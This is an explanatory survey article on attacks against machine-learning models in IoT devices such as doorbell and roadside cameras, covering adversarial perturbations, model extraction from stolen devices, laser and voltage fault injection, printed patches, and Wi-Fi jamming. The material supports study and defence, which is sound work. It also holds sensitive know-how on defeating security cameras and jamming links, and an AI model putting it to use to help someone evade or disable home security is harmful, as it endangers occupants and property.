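# Attacks on machine-learning models in Internet of Things devices: jamming, side channels, interception, botnets and denial of service

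## What does it mean to attack a model on a connected device?

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of everyday and industrial objects that have sensors or actuators, a small computer and a network connection. Examples include cameras, smart speakers, wearables, factory sensors and home gateways. Many of these devices now run machine-learning models, which are programs whose behaviour comes more from examples than from rules written by a programmer. Many others supply data to models that run elsewhere. Attacking such a model means deliberately trying to learn its secrets, make its outputs wrong or stop them from arriving. Jamming, side-channel attacks, interception, botnets and distributed denial of service all threaten connected devices whether or not a model is present, and each can reach a model by a different route.

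### From the doorstep to the phone

A doorbell camera has most of the relevant parts. When a visitor walks up to Google's Nest Doorbell, the image sensor turns light into video frames, each a grid of numbers. An object detection model takes in the frames and outputs boxes around people, packages, animals and vehicles, as a Nest engineer explains in *Ask a Techspert* (Grippi, 2021). If a box is labeled "person", the doorbell sends an alert through the home Wi-Fi and the internet to the owner's phone.

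The detector learns through training. A training algorithm runs the model on an example, compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the model's weights, a large set of numbers, to bring the next output a little closer. Zhu and Senepin (2021) report 40 million training images in *11 things to love about the new Nest Cam and Doorbell*. Google also made artificial images, including 2.5 million of cats. The doorbell then performs inference, which means running the trained model on new inputs, up to 7.5 times a second. The weights hold the results of the training, so anyone who copies them gets the detector without collecting any images.

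The detector also makes mistakes that nobody planned. In Grippi's examples, it labels a crawling child as an animal and a statue as a person, and a picture on a T-shirt sets off an alert. An attack differs only in that someone chose the conditions that cause the mistake. An owner who sees only that an alert didn't come will often have no way to tell an attack from an unplanned mistake.

### Where the model runs

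What an attacker can reach depends on where the model is, and there are three basic arrangements.

In on-device inference, the model runs on the doorbell itself. Google moved object detection onto its cameras in 2021, and Zhu and Senepin note that the devices can keep recording events for up to a week without power or Wi-Fi. The detector can work without sending frames out of the house, but its weights are stored in a device on an outside wall. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) point out in their review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* that an attacker with physical access or privileged software access can copy the complete model from a device's storage.

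The device can instead send its data to a model on a server. Ring (2025), Amazon's doorbell company, said in written answers about its Familiar Faces feature that face recognition happens "in the cloud, not on the device", so the doorbell sends video to a data centre, where the weights stay. Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026) describes the scheme that the company is now rolling out as its default. The doorbell detects motion, notifies the owner and encrypts the video with keys that change frequently. Ring receives a copy of those keys that it can unlock only inside a hardware-isolated enclave. It uses the copy for features such as Video Search and deletes it after 24 hours. Customers who choose end-to-end encryption give Ring no keys and lose Video Search and automatic descriptions. Ring says an older version of that option also disables Person Detection, which suggests that this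 feature depended on a server that could decrypt the frames.

Current products often combine the two. Akella (2025), in *Gemini for Home*, calls Google's version a "split compute model", in which a model on the camera supplies selected frames and metadata to a larger model in the cloud, which also uses the event video. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, the larger model's output includes written descriptions of events, shorter versions for notifications and a daily summary. One alert may therefore depend on both models and the link between them.

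The third arrangement is for training. In federated learning, many devices train one shared model while their raw data stay where they are. Each device computes an update to the weights from its own data and sends only that update to a server, which combines the updates and returns the improved model to every device. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, trace the idea to phone keyboards and recommendation systems. A fleet of doorbells could in principle learn the same way from the scenes at their own doors. Tsiatsikas and colleagues hold that stealing a whole model is much harder here because many participants share it between them. That is doubtful for ordinary federated learning, and it fits poorly with their own description, in which the server sends the global model back to every node.

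### What an attacker can harm

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attackers' objectives by the property that the attack violates, which in plain words is secrecy, correctness or availability.

Secrecy covers the model and the data. A thief may want the model's weights or its architecture (the layout of its layers and connections). Another attacker may want to know which pictures were in the training set, or who is standing at the door right now. The taxonomy uses "privacy" for the loss of both model secrets and training data, where traditional computer security would use "confidentiality". Correctness, or integrity, fails when an attacker gets the model to produce an output that serves the attacker, such as a camera frame with no box drawn around the burglar at the door. Availability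 fails when the output does not arrive in time to be useful, for example when the detector finds the burglar but the alert reaches the owner's phone an hour later.

Three terms describe attacks on the model itself. Evasion means shaping an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. Poisoning means corrupting the data or updates from which the model learns during training. Model extraction means recovering a model's structure or weights without permission. The attacker can then practise evasion on the stolen copy.

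Attacks are classified by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Black-box conditions give a model only limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find an input that fools a classifier. An attacker can also train a substitute model, build a deceptive input against it and try that input on the real target, where it often works too.

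### The arithmetic of a small change

Most research on evasion starts from one optimisation problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that has become standard. With d for the change and e for its limit (papers usually write δ and ε), the attacker's task is:

maximise L(w, x + d, y) over all d with ‖d‖∞ ≤ e

Here x is the original input, which for the doorbell is a frame written as a list of pixel values, and y is the correct answer, "person". The model's weights, w, stay fixed. The loss, L, is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. The change d has one entry for each pixel value, and ‖d‖∞ is the largest of those entries, ignoring their signs, so the condition means that no pixel value may change by more than e. A d that makes the model give a wrong answer is called an adversarial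 perturbation.

Training adjusts w to make the loss small, and the attacker adjusts d to make it large. Mądry and colleagues combined the two into one objective, choosing the weights that minimise the average loss after an attacker has made the most damaging change the bound allows. Training this way makes a model harder to attack but doesn't fully protect it. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, their network classified only 46% of images correctly under a white-box attack with many steps.

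To find d, the attacker usually computes the gradient, which shows the direction to move each pixel value to raise the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value by the full e in that direction in a single step. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and pulls d back inside the limit after each one.

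According to Goodfellow and colleagues, changes too small to notice can affect a model's output because they add up across its inputs. In a model that multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results, suppose each input changes by e, upward if its weight is positive and downward if it is negative. The sum then grows by e × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. If e is 0.007 and m is, for illustration, 0.01, the sum shifts by only 0.007 with 100 inputs, but by about 10.5 with the roughly 150,000 inputs of a colour image 224 pixels square. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its positive and negative contributions tend to cancel. Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Using an e of 0.007, about the smallest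 step an 8-bit image can record, they changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

The formula assumes that the attacker controls the numbers that enter the model, but a visitor on the doorstep controls only what is in front of the lens. A printed pattern has to keep working at different distances and angles and in changing light. Vassilev and colleagues add that object detectors are harder to fool than plain classifiers, because the attacker has to defeat many candidate boxes at several scales. Someone who can alter the video on its way to a server comes much closer to having the control that the formula assumes.

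The formula is also too strict in one respect. The limit e usually means "so small that a person would not notice", but at many doors no person is watching. Attackers outside laboratories already seem to have realised this. ID.me, a US identity-verification service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people in the second half of 2020. In another case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising anything.

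### Five ways in

Evasion, poisoning and extraction describe what happens to a model. The five attacks that follow describe how an attacker gets there.

Jamming means transmitting radio energy that stops a receiver from decoding the intended signal. A side-channel attack infers secret information about a computation from side effects such as its power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing. Interception means listening in on a connection. In its active form, the man-in-the-middle attack, an attacker secretly sits between two communicating parties and reads or changes their messages. A botnet is a group of hijacked machines that one operator controls. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines send traffic at once so that the target cannot serve its users.

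| Attack | Harm it mainly causes | How near the attacker must be |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Availability | Within radio range |
| Side-channel attack | Secrecy | Usually at or beside the device, or running software on it |
| Interception | Secrecy; correctness too if the attacker changes the data | Anywhere on the path, often on the same local network |
| Botnet | Depends on the operator's orders; most often the availability of someone else's service | Anywhere on the internet |
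| DDoS | Availability | Anywhere on the internet |

The botnet row fits the table least well, because a botnet is a resource that can be used to cause different kinds of harm. The best-known example is Mirai, a large botnet of compromised IoT devices. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Unraveling Attacks in Machine Learning-based IoT Ecosystems* that its 2016 DDoS attack paralysed communication infrastructure along the US East Coast. The same kind of botnet could send false updates to a federated model, which would harm the model's correctness. Jamming also fits less well when a model takes radio signals as its input, because a carefully shaped transmission may produce a wrong answer instead of no answer.

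Other authors classify these attacks differently. *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* groups them by IoT system layer and puts the man-in-the-middle attack in the data-processing layer, while Sen and Dasgupta put it under communication. Tsiatsikas and colleagues use six families, including "physical" and "intellectual property". A power measurement that reveals a model's weights could fit either, so they classify each study by its main technique rather than the attacker's final purpose. Classifying the route of an attack separately from its harm avoids this ambiguity.

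Vassilev and colleagues draw a stricter boundary in their taxonomy, which covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the underlying platform to ordinary cybersecurity. This division is sensible for a standards body but hard to maintain for connected devices. For example, if a doorbell's detector runs on a server, jamming the doorbell's Wi-Fi prevents the owner from getting an alert without changing the model.

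### The model as target and the model as guard

Machine learning is also used to protect devices and the models on them, such as the doorbell's person detector. A home gateway may run an intrusion detection system, which is software that watches network traffic or device behaviour and flags suspected attacks. Many of these systems now contain a trained model. If an intruder hijacks the doorbell and makes it send floods of packets, the gateway's model should label that traffic as an attack.

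Surveys often don't separate these roles. Liu and colleagues introduce machine learning in IoT mainly through models that identify devices and detect malware, then cover attacks on models in general, including some on those same detectors. *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* reviews experiments only on intrusion detection, malware detection and device identification, so its findings apply to security models and only indirectly to the models in cameras or speakers.

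The confusion is understandable because a guard is also a model, and evasion works on it in the same way. In the formula, x becomes a description of network traffic and y becomes "attack". The limit on d is now that the altered traffic must still do its malicious job, whether or not it looks the same to a person. Vassilev and colleagues list successful evasions of learned detectors for malware's control traffic and for the domain names that botnets generate, all of which were demonstrations by researchers, not attacks in the wild.

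Readers of results in this field therefore need to know which model an accuracy figure describes. Suppose that a gateway's model catches 99% of recorded botnet traffic. That figure describes the model protecting the network, tested on traffic that nobody had shaped to evade it. It would take a separate experiment to find out whether a patterned jacket can hide a visitor from the doorbell camera.

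## Why does being near people make a deployed model easier to attack?

Many attacks on device models depend on where the attacker is. For example, someone who wears a patterned jacket to hide from a doorbell camera has to stand on the doorstep. In a data centre, guards and locked doors prevent most attackers from getting close. Jin, Katsis and colleagues (2022) observe in *Edge Security* that threat models for cloud computing generally leave out physical access, while for devices at the edge of the network it is one of the first advantages an attacker has. A doorbell's manufacturer cannot control who walks up to the door or stop an attacker from buying the same doorbell in a shop.

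### Five distances

The table takes the attacker on the other side of the world as its baseline and lists what each closer position adds.

| Attacker's position | What it adds to a remote attacker's options |
|---|---|
| Holding the device | Access to storage and debug connections, and unlimited time to work on the hardware |
| Within centimetres | Measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions or disturbing it with pulses |
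| In the same room or within radio range | Influence over what the sensors pick up, and over the wireless link |
| On the same local network | Direct contact with devices that the router hides, and often a chance to watch their traffic |
| Anywhere on the internet | Nothing: the attacker has only what the device or its cloud service exposes |

A home router gives all the devices behind it one public address, so an outsider normally can't tell which devices are there. Jin and colleagues describe a flaw that let outsiders find and probe those devices after one of them connected to a malicious site. A visitor with the Wi-Fi password can find and probe them without such a flaw, because the visitor is already on the local network.

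The rows of the table don't always correspond to physical distance. An attacker in another country who hijacks a smart plug is on the same local network as the doorbell beside it. A bright enough light can reach a sensor from across a street. Any unit of the same product may work as well for copying a model as the one on the victim's wall.

Having the device also lets an attacker work unobserved. A cloud service can count queries and block an account that sends too many, but someone who has a camera can run its model all night and, if the camera breaks, buy another. Jin and colleagues similarly say that hardware attacks become more practical when the attacker can work in an isolated and stable environment.

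### With the device in hand

A device must store its model even while the power is off, usually in flash memory. Someone who holds the device can try to read that memory through the device's own software, or remove the chip and read it directly. Encryption helps only if the attacker can't get the key, but a camera that restarts by itself after a power cut must contain some means of decrypting its own data.

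Attackers can also use debug connections, the contacts on the circuit board that engineers use to load software and find errors. Manufacturers often leave them active in the finished product. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks on models that run on microcontrollers, the very small computers inside sensors and wearables. It explains that an unprotected debug connection can give an attacker a command line on the device or a full copy of its memory, and cites researchers who extracted memory from three Amazon products and from devices made by Google, LG, Samsung and Asus. If the connection also allows writing, an attacker can alter the weights, replace the model or change the code that prepares its inputs.

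In *AI'll Be Watching You*, Tracey, Schulz and colleagues (2024), who work for the AI security company HiddenLayer, took this approach to inexpensive Wyze home cameras. After gaining full control of a camera's software, they found its person detector inside a program file. Settings files next to it listed five classes (person, vehicle, pet, package and face) and the confidence scores that a detection had to reach. By editing those files, the team made the camera report a person as a package without changing the model's weights. Wyze had not yet published the software for a newer camera when it was released, so the team removed the camera's memory chip and read the software from it.

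### Making the hardware err

If the storage is locked, an attacker can still interfere with the chip while it computes. Fault injection means briefly pushing a chip outside its normal operating conditions so that it makes an error. *DeepLaser* (2018) compares the usual methods. The most basic is disturbing the supply voltage or the clock signal, which can disrupt the order of instructions. An electromagnetic pulse can target one area of the chip, and a laser can flip a single bit.

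The effect of flipping a bit depends on its position. If a model stores a weight of 5 as the 8-bit integer 00000101, flipping the last bit gives 4, which will rarely change the model's answer, but flipping the first gives −123. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which is large enough to outweigh everything else in the calculation.

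A laser can change individual bits on ordinary IoT hardware. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) reports tests on a 32-bit microcontroller in which a laser changed a 0 to a 1 as the processor read a value from flash memory. Moving the laser spot along one axis selected which of the 32 bits changed. The laser altered only the value being read, not the copy in flash, so a later check of the stored weights would show them intact.

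Other faults make the processor skip an instruction. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) reviews earlier work in which a laser caused misclassifications this way on an 8-bit microcontroller. The attack needed 5 to 15 faults and worked less well on networks with more neurons. In another experiment, voltage disturbances caused more misclassifications when they hit early layers, presumably because later layers built on the damaged results. The 2026 paper combines faults with a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has hidden in a model and that a trigger activates. The trigger is usually a pattern in the input, which a defender could look for, but when the trigger is a hardware fault, the input can look normal.

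Faults can reveal weights too. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) describes earlier research that recovered a trained network's parameters by flipping their signs. For example, in a model that adds up weighted inputs, an input x with weight w contributes wx to the sum, so flipping the sign of w changes the sum by 2wx. An attacker who knows x and can measure the change can work out w.

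Fault attacks face large practical obstacles. Huckelberry and colleagues say they are often expensive, can break the device, and require very detailed knowledge of it and "nation-state level tooling". That phrase seems too strong for voltage disturbances, which researchers produce with modest laboratory equipment, but it is more accurate for lasers. Work on commercial AI hardware is also at an early stage. Before the 2026 study of Intel's plug-in accelerator, researchers had caused errors on it by applying several consecutive pulses while it ran a small network, but had not established which parts of the chip were sensitive or whether a fault lasted beyond the inference it disturbed.

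Simpler methods often achieve the same end. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) points out that an attacker who only wants to stop a model from responding can cut its power. Someone who can already rewrite the weights has little reason to alter them with a laser. Fault injection is more attractive when other routes are closed, and researchers have used it to get past secure boot, the startup check that rejects unapproved software.

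### In front of the sensor

An attacker within range of a device's sensors can control what its model receives without touching the device, sometimes by exploiting a weakness in the sensor itself. In *Light Commands* (2020), Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues aimed lasers at the microphones of smart speakers, phones and other voice-controlled devices. The microphones were meant to respond only to sound, but they also produced an electrical signal when light of varying brightness struck them. The researchers varied the light to match a recorded voice and issued silent commands from up to 110 metres away. The speech model correctly recognised commands that nobody had spoken, so training it to resist adversarial perturbations would not have helped.

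Cameras are built to respond to light, and the attacker's difficulty is making a pattern that still works after the camera captures it. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) measures how much effectiveness a pattern can lose in that step. The tests used square patches computed to lower the confidence of two object detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. In the table, a higher number means the detector remained more confident about the object.

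| Average confidence | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Patch inserted into the digital image | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Same patch printed and placed in the scene | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Printing the patch removed about four-fifths of its effect on YOLOv3 and three-quarters of its effect on Faster R-CNN. Tests that only edit image files can therefore greatly overstate the danger to an installed camera.

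Patterns designed for the physical world work better. According to *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), printed patches hid the people wearing them from pedestrian detectors and kept working despite moderate changes in pose and viewpoint. They worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres, roughly how far a visitor stands from a doorbell.

Tracey and colleagues tried a cruder attack on the Wyze camera, holding a printed photograph of a car in front of a person. The detector reported a vehicle with a confidence of 0.87 and no person. When they digitally masked the car in the same picture, the detector found the person at 0.82. A photograph of a dog lowered the person score to 0.45, just under the 0.5 needed for an alert. But small changes in distance or angle could alter the result, and the team judged these pictures too unreliable for a real attack.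 A burglar would also have to hold the photograph in front of them while approaching the house.

### The stolen Flock camera

A theft reported in September 2026 showed how much data attackers can get from a deployed device by physically taking it. Flock Safety sells roadside cameras that photograph passing vehicles and let police search the records by licence plate. In *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software*, Cox (2026) reports that a group calling itself stegan0gram pulled down one of the cameras from above a road and copied nearly all the data in it. The group gave the files to the news site 404 Media and to Distributed Denial of Secrets, a transparency nonprofit that passed them to WIRED. The two outlets examined the files together and published their stories on 16 September.

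Flock had said that on-device encryption protected its cameras, but the hackers found several unencrypted sections of storage in the camera, which ran a version of Android. *Why just destroy them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of these sections, labelled "media", held an encryption key that opened another section containing much of the camera's video and still images. Much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted, and the hackers could not read it.

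TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) reports that the readable data included the clips, each one to two seconds long and without sound. Separate logs covered about 21 days, during which the camera produced roughly 1.6 million images of 50,200 vehicles. It typically took about 28 images of each vehicle, chose and cropped the useful frames, and uploaded them over the mobile network.

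The hackers had also copied the camera's detection models. WIRED ran them on test footage, and they found a person in an ordinary selfie, according to Digital Trends' *Hackers tore down a Flock camera*, so the models also worked away from the roadside camera. They detected people, vehicles, bicycles and shapes that resembled licence plates. Tests on the recovered clips found people in 11 videos, all on motorcycles. In one clip, the plate detector had cropped an American flag patch on a saddlebag as if it were a plate.

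The thieves got only the first stage of a two-stage system. The second stage, which reads the plates and identifies a vehicle's make and colour, appears to run on Flock's servers, and TechSpot notes that the investigation involved no remote breach of the company's cloud network. Hiding a car from the first stage might keep its plate from reaching the second, but perhaps not always, since Tom's Hardware's *Hackers find encryption keys stored on stolen Flock camera despite company's denials* says that the camera sends original images to the servers along with the crops.

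Flock responded that removing or tampering with its cameras is illegal. In a statement quoted in Blaze Media's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026), the company also said that nobody had reported the matter through its vulnerability disclosure process and that it lacked the detail to assess the claims. It invited the hackers to submit their technical findings.

In 2025 the security researcher Jon Gaines had taken apart a Flock reader and documented flaws that could give an attacker full control. Flock acknowledged the findings but said that exploiting the flaws required physical access, and that images stayed on a camera only briefly after upload. People later did get physical access. The thousands of stored clips also cast doubt on the second claim, as do more than 27,000 logged errors from attempts to save images when the storage was full.

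### From one copy to every unit

Copying a detector from one camera matters to the owners of other cameras if theirs contain the same detector. This is often likely, because a manufacturer has little reason to train a different model for each unit. Tracey and colleagues found that Wyze's servers supplied detector files according to the camera's product model and software version, which suggests that all cameras of one type and version received the same files. Every camera the team checked also encrypted its logs with the same key. A flaw that Wyze had fixed in one camera in January 2024 reappeared in a newer camera released in March, and Wyze fixed it there after the team reported it.

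An attacker who has a copy of the model has white-box knowledge of every device that runs the same weights. The attacker can compute gradients, test thousands of patterns in private and use only the best one on a stranger's camera. Two cameras with identical weights give practically the same output for the same frame, so the attack doesn't have to transfer between different models. The remaining uncertainty comes from each camera's lens, lighting and position, the same factors that made the printed patches lose most of their effectiveness.

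The best figures on how much a copy of a model helps an attacker come from phone apps. In their review, Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a tool that converted 92.6% of 244 compiled models from real apps into a form that let an attacker compute gradients. White-box attacks then succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for ordinary black-box attacks. That ratio can't be assumed to hold for doorbells, because the images were fed straight into phone models and the black-box figure depends heavily on the method. In another study in the review, attacks using substitute models trained on an app's inputs and outputs succeeded 66.6% of the time on average across ten apps.

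A copy of one model can help an attacker target related models. Developers often start from a public model and adjust it for their own product. One attack identified the public model that an app's model was based on and used it to build deceptive inputs, with success rates above 70% on real Android apps. In another test on ten apps, finding a similar public model made attacks more than three times as successful as blind ones. If cameras follow the same pattern, an attacker who stole a detector may keep some advantage even after it is retrained.

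There is less evidence on physical cameras, but it supports the same conclusion. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) describes patches that an attacker displays on a phone screen to avoid face recognition. The researchers computed the patches on substitute models and used them against a commercial camera whose model they could not inspect. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* describes a project by the security specialist Bill Swearingen, who designed a patterned car wrap to use against Flock cameras. According to ZURB's *Flock lost dozens of city contracts*, the wrap worked against a Flock camera in a demonstration on a Toyota Yaris at the hacker conference DEF CON, and Swearingen's patterns also defeated 11 open-source detectors. A single public demonstration by someone who sells the patterns on clothing is weak evidence of how often they work in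 traffic.

None of these tests covers the whole attack, from stealing a device to fooling a stranger's camera. WIRED showed that the Flock detectors can run outside the original device, and other researchers showed that white-box access helps attackers and that some patterns still work after being printed. The evidence makes each step plausible, but the attack could become much less effective from one step to the next.

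### Is distance really a protection?

There is a good case that the attention to nearness is misplaced. Running a model on the device keeps the raw data off the network, and Tsiatsikas and colleagues argue that this reduces exposure to network attacks and narrows the attack surface to the device itself. A criminal in another country can't intercept video that a doorbell never uploads. Physical attackers also have to attack devices one at a time. To get the footage from one camera above a road, Stegan0gram had to take it down and risk arrest.

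Remote attackers avoid that trouble. Mirai assembled its botnet over the internet. On a smaller scale, 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet* describes live video from Flock's cameras that reporters could watch online in December 2025. On one stream they saw a camera zoom in on a man rollerblading in Brookhaven, Georgia, and follow him down a bike path. In October 2026, Schneier (2026) drew attention to an attack in France where hackers took over the software controlling supermarket refrigeration units and, according to one chain, heated some of them to 50°C overnight.

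The standard severity scale also rates attacks as more severe when they can be made from farther away. Huckelberry and colleagues score attacks with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. Reading a device's memory with physical access scores 4.6, and eavesdropping on its local network scores 6.5. The attacker's position accounts for the entire difference, because both attacks are rated as easy to carry out, requiring no privileges and causing a serious loss of secrecy. An attack with the same ratings that could be made over the internet would score 7.5.

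That gap reflects how many people could attempt the attack, and is a poor measure of how easily someone already there would succeed. The same survey rates reading memory by hand as low in complexity and a man-in-the-middle attack as high. The score also covers only the damage to one device, not what the thief might do to other devices with the copied model.

The comparison with Mirai also mixes different goals. Mirai's operator wanted network connections, and whoever heated the French freezers did not need a detector. Being close helps an attacker who wants the model, but it is not always necessary. Tracey and colleagues could download the Wyze detector files from the manufacturer's servers using public product information. Researchers who examined more than 200,000 Android apps extracted 16,500 models, many of them directly from the app packages, and found that more elaborate techniques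 based on memory and side channels often failed outside the laboratory. The models in the Wyze files and app packages were exposed because vendors distributed them, and physically securing every device would not have prevented this.

Being near people makes an individual device's model easier to attack. An attacker who can get close has routes to the model that remain open even when the vendor has made no mistake in securing the network. Some of these attacks, such as hiding from a camera, have no real remote equivalent unless the attacker can get at the video itself. Remote attacks have still affected more devices so far, and a copied model only partly narrows that gap. An attacker can use the copy to prepare a pattern against thousands of cameras at once, but someone still has to carry the pattern past each camera.

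## What happens to a model when its radio link is jammed?

A burglar with a jammer only has to block a camera's messages, and doesn't need a copy of the camera's model or a pattern that fools it. The effect of jamming on a model depends on where the model runs and how much of its data still gets through.

### Why a nearby jammer wins

A radio receiver picks up the wanted signal along with other transmissions on the same frequencies and noise from its own electronics. It can decode the wanted signal only if that signal is strong enough compared with the rest. A jammer adds energy to the same frequencies until the ratio of the wanted signal to interference and noise is too low for reliable communication (*Cooperative Mitigation against Learning-Based Reactive Jammers*, 2026).

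The jamming-to-signal ratio compares the two directly. It is the jammer's power, J, divided by the wanted signal's power, S, both measured at the receiver. Engineers usually give it in decibels (dB):

ratio in dB = 10 × log₁₀(J / S)

At a jammer-to-signal ratio of 0 dB, the jammer and the legitimate signal are equally strong. At 10 dB the jammer is ten times as strong, and at 20 dB a hundred times. Links fail at different ratios because slow, robust signals tolerate more interference than fast ones.

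The ratio depends heavily on distance, because received power in free space falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a doorbell is 12 metres from the router and 3 metres from a jammer that transmits with the same power. The jammer's signal reaches the doorbell (12/3)² = 16 times as strong as the router's, which is about 12 dB. Halving the jammer's distance adds another 6 dB. In a real house, the ratio is often worse for the doorbell, because the router's signal has to pass through walls and the jammer's may not.

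A jammer beside a Wi-Fi doorbell can hold up its video even when the router could still have decoded it. Although the doorbell mostly sends data, it listens before it transmits and waits while the channel is busy. It also expects the router to acknowledge what it sends, and the jammer can drown out those acknowledgements.

*Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026) reports jamming tests on a Wi-Fi network. A wideband jammer cut the data rate by 94–96%, to 220–290 kilobits per second. That is too slow for ordinary high-definition video, though a short text alert might still get through. A narrowband jammer moving at walking pace cut the rate by about 90% as it came close.

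The same effect limits the range of a burglar's jammer. CE Pro's *Tech-Savvy Burglars Use Wi-Fi Jammer to Disable Home Security Systems* describes a 2022 break-in in Connecticut where, according to the arrest warrant, thieves disabled cameras by hand and with a jammer. One camera by the swimming pool was apparently out of the jammer's range.

### When jammers transmit

Jammers differ in when they transmit, which also affects how soon anyone notices them.

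| Type | When it transmits | How easily people notice |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | All the time | Easily, because many wireless devices nearby fail together |
| Sweeping | All the time, moving from channel to channel | Less easily, because each device has short, repeated interruptions |
| Pulsed | In bursts, at regular or random times | Less easily, because the link partly works and may just seem poor |
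| Reactive | Only when it detects a transmission | With difficulty, because the channel is quiet whenever nobody is sending |

*JamShield* (2025) tested constant, random and reactive jammers over the air. Its constant jammer covered all three non-overlapping Wi-Fi channels in the 2.4 GHz band. A pulsed jammer can concentrate its power in time. *Density-First Design of Anti-Jamming Sparse Spreading Codes for NB-IoT* (2026) models a jammer with average power P that is on for a fraction r of the time and transmits at P/r during each pulse. If it is on for a tenth of the time, its pulses are ten times (10 dB) as strong as the signal from a constant jammer with the same average power.

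Reactive jamming can be very brief. Transmissions on LoRaWAN, a long-range, low-power network for sensors, begin with a known pattern that a jammer can recognise. *Impact of Reactive Jamming Attacks on LoRaWAN* (2025) found that jamming a small part of each message was enough to lose many of them, provided the jammer's signal was strong enough relative to the sensor's.

*On the Resilience of 5G NR Against Jamming* (2026) describes continuous noise across a wide band as a far more likely attack than selective jamming, which is stealthier but requires synchronisation and detailed knowledge of the system. Continuous noise also affects people who aren't the target. In Kerala Express' *Burglary ring targeted Indian and South Asian families*, a Massachusetts prosecutor cites disruption to neighbours' television streaming during break-ins as a reason to believe that burglars were using jammers.

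### Detectors on the device and on a server

An on-device model keeps working when its radio link is jammed. A doorbell's detector still detects a burglar, and a camera that can record without Wi-Fi, such as Google's Nest, may keep the footage. But the alert doesn't reach the owner in time to help. If a larger cloud model writes the event descriptions, those will also be missing or late.

When a device's radio link is jammed, a model on a server receives its inputs late or not at all. Networks usually resend lost packets (the small units in which data travel). If each packet is lost with probability p, independently of the others, it needs 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, which is 1.25 attempts at 20% loss, 2.5 at 60% and 20 at 95%. Resending takes time, so a doorbell camera's image of a burglar may reach the server intact but only after the burglar has left. Until it arrives, the model has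 only older frames of an empty doorstep.

A system can also run the model on whatever data arrives, without resending lost packets. Itahara, Nishio and Yamamoto (2021), in *Packet-Loss-Tolerant Split Inference for Delay-Sensitive Deep Learning in Lossy Wireless Networks*, cite earlier work in which an ordinary image model on a server stayed accurate when packet loss was below 1%. They split an image classifier between a device and a server, with the device sending the numbers from a middle layer. To make the model tolerate much heavier loss, they randomly set some of those numbers to zero during training, so the later layers learned to work without them. The device also shuffled the numbers before putting them into packets, so a lost packet left scattered gaps instead of one large hole. The classifier remained accurate with 60% of packets lost, but training for heavy loss can lower accuracy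 on a clean link.

Some detectors tolerate missing data without special training. *Low-Latency Scalable Streaming for Event-Based Vision* (2024) tested a detector on road footage from an event camera, which reports changes in brightness at each pixel instead of sending whole frames. Detection stayed good with most of the events discarded. But at 1 megabit per second, mean average precision, a standard score for detectors that runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.50. A model's accuracy may therefore change little until the link is very bad, and then drop quickly.

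These experiments removed data in a controlled way, but a jammer near the device can block everything for several minutes, and no training helps a server that receives nothing. *COMSPLIT* (2024) describes a fallback called early exit for a model split between device and server. When the channel is bad, the device's part of the model produces its own output instead of waiting for the server. The device then has an answer, though probably a less accurate one, but it still can't send the alert over the jammed link.

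### Training with missing updates

In federated learning, jamming stops some devices from sending updates or receiving the improved model. The damage depends partly on whether the server waits for every device's update. Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026, *FLINT*) jammed selected devices on a 5G test network where three devices took part in training. For one type of model, when the server waited for every update, jammed rounds averaged 243 seconds instead of 44, and total training time rose by 152%. Final accuracy was almost unchanged, at 0.894 with jamming and 0.892 without.

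When the server did not wait, training continued with stale and partial contributions. In one test, the shared model's loss kept rising for about 15 updates after a short period of jamming ended. The model then recovered, reaching a final accuracy of 0.626, compared with 0.628 without jamming. Continuous jamming of a different model raised the loss much further. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends training without waiting as a defence, along with coding methods that let the server proceed when updates are missing. The 5G results suggest that not waiting avoids a delay but puts the model at risk, and is worthwhile only if the jamming is short.

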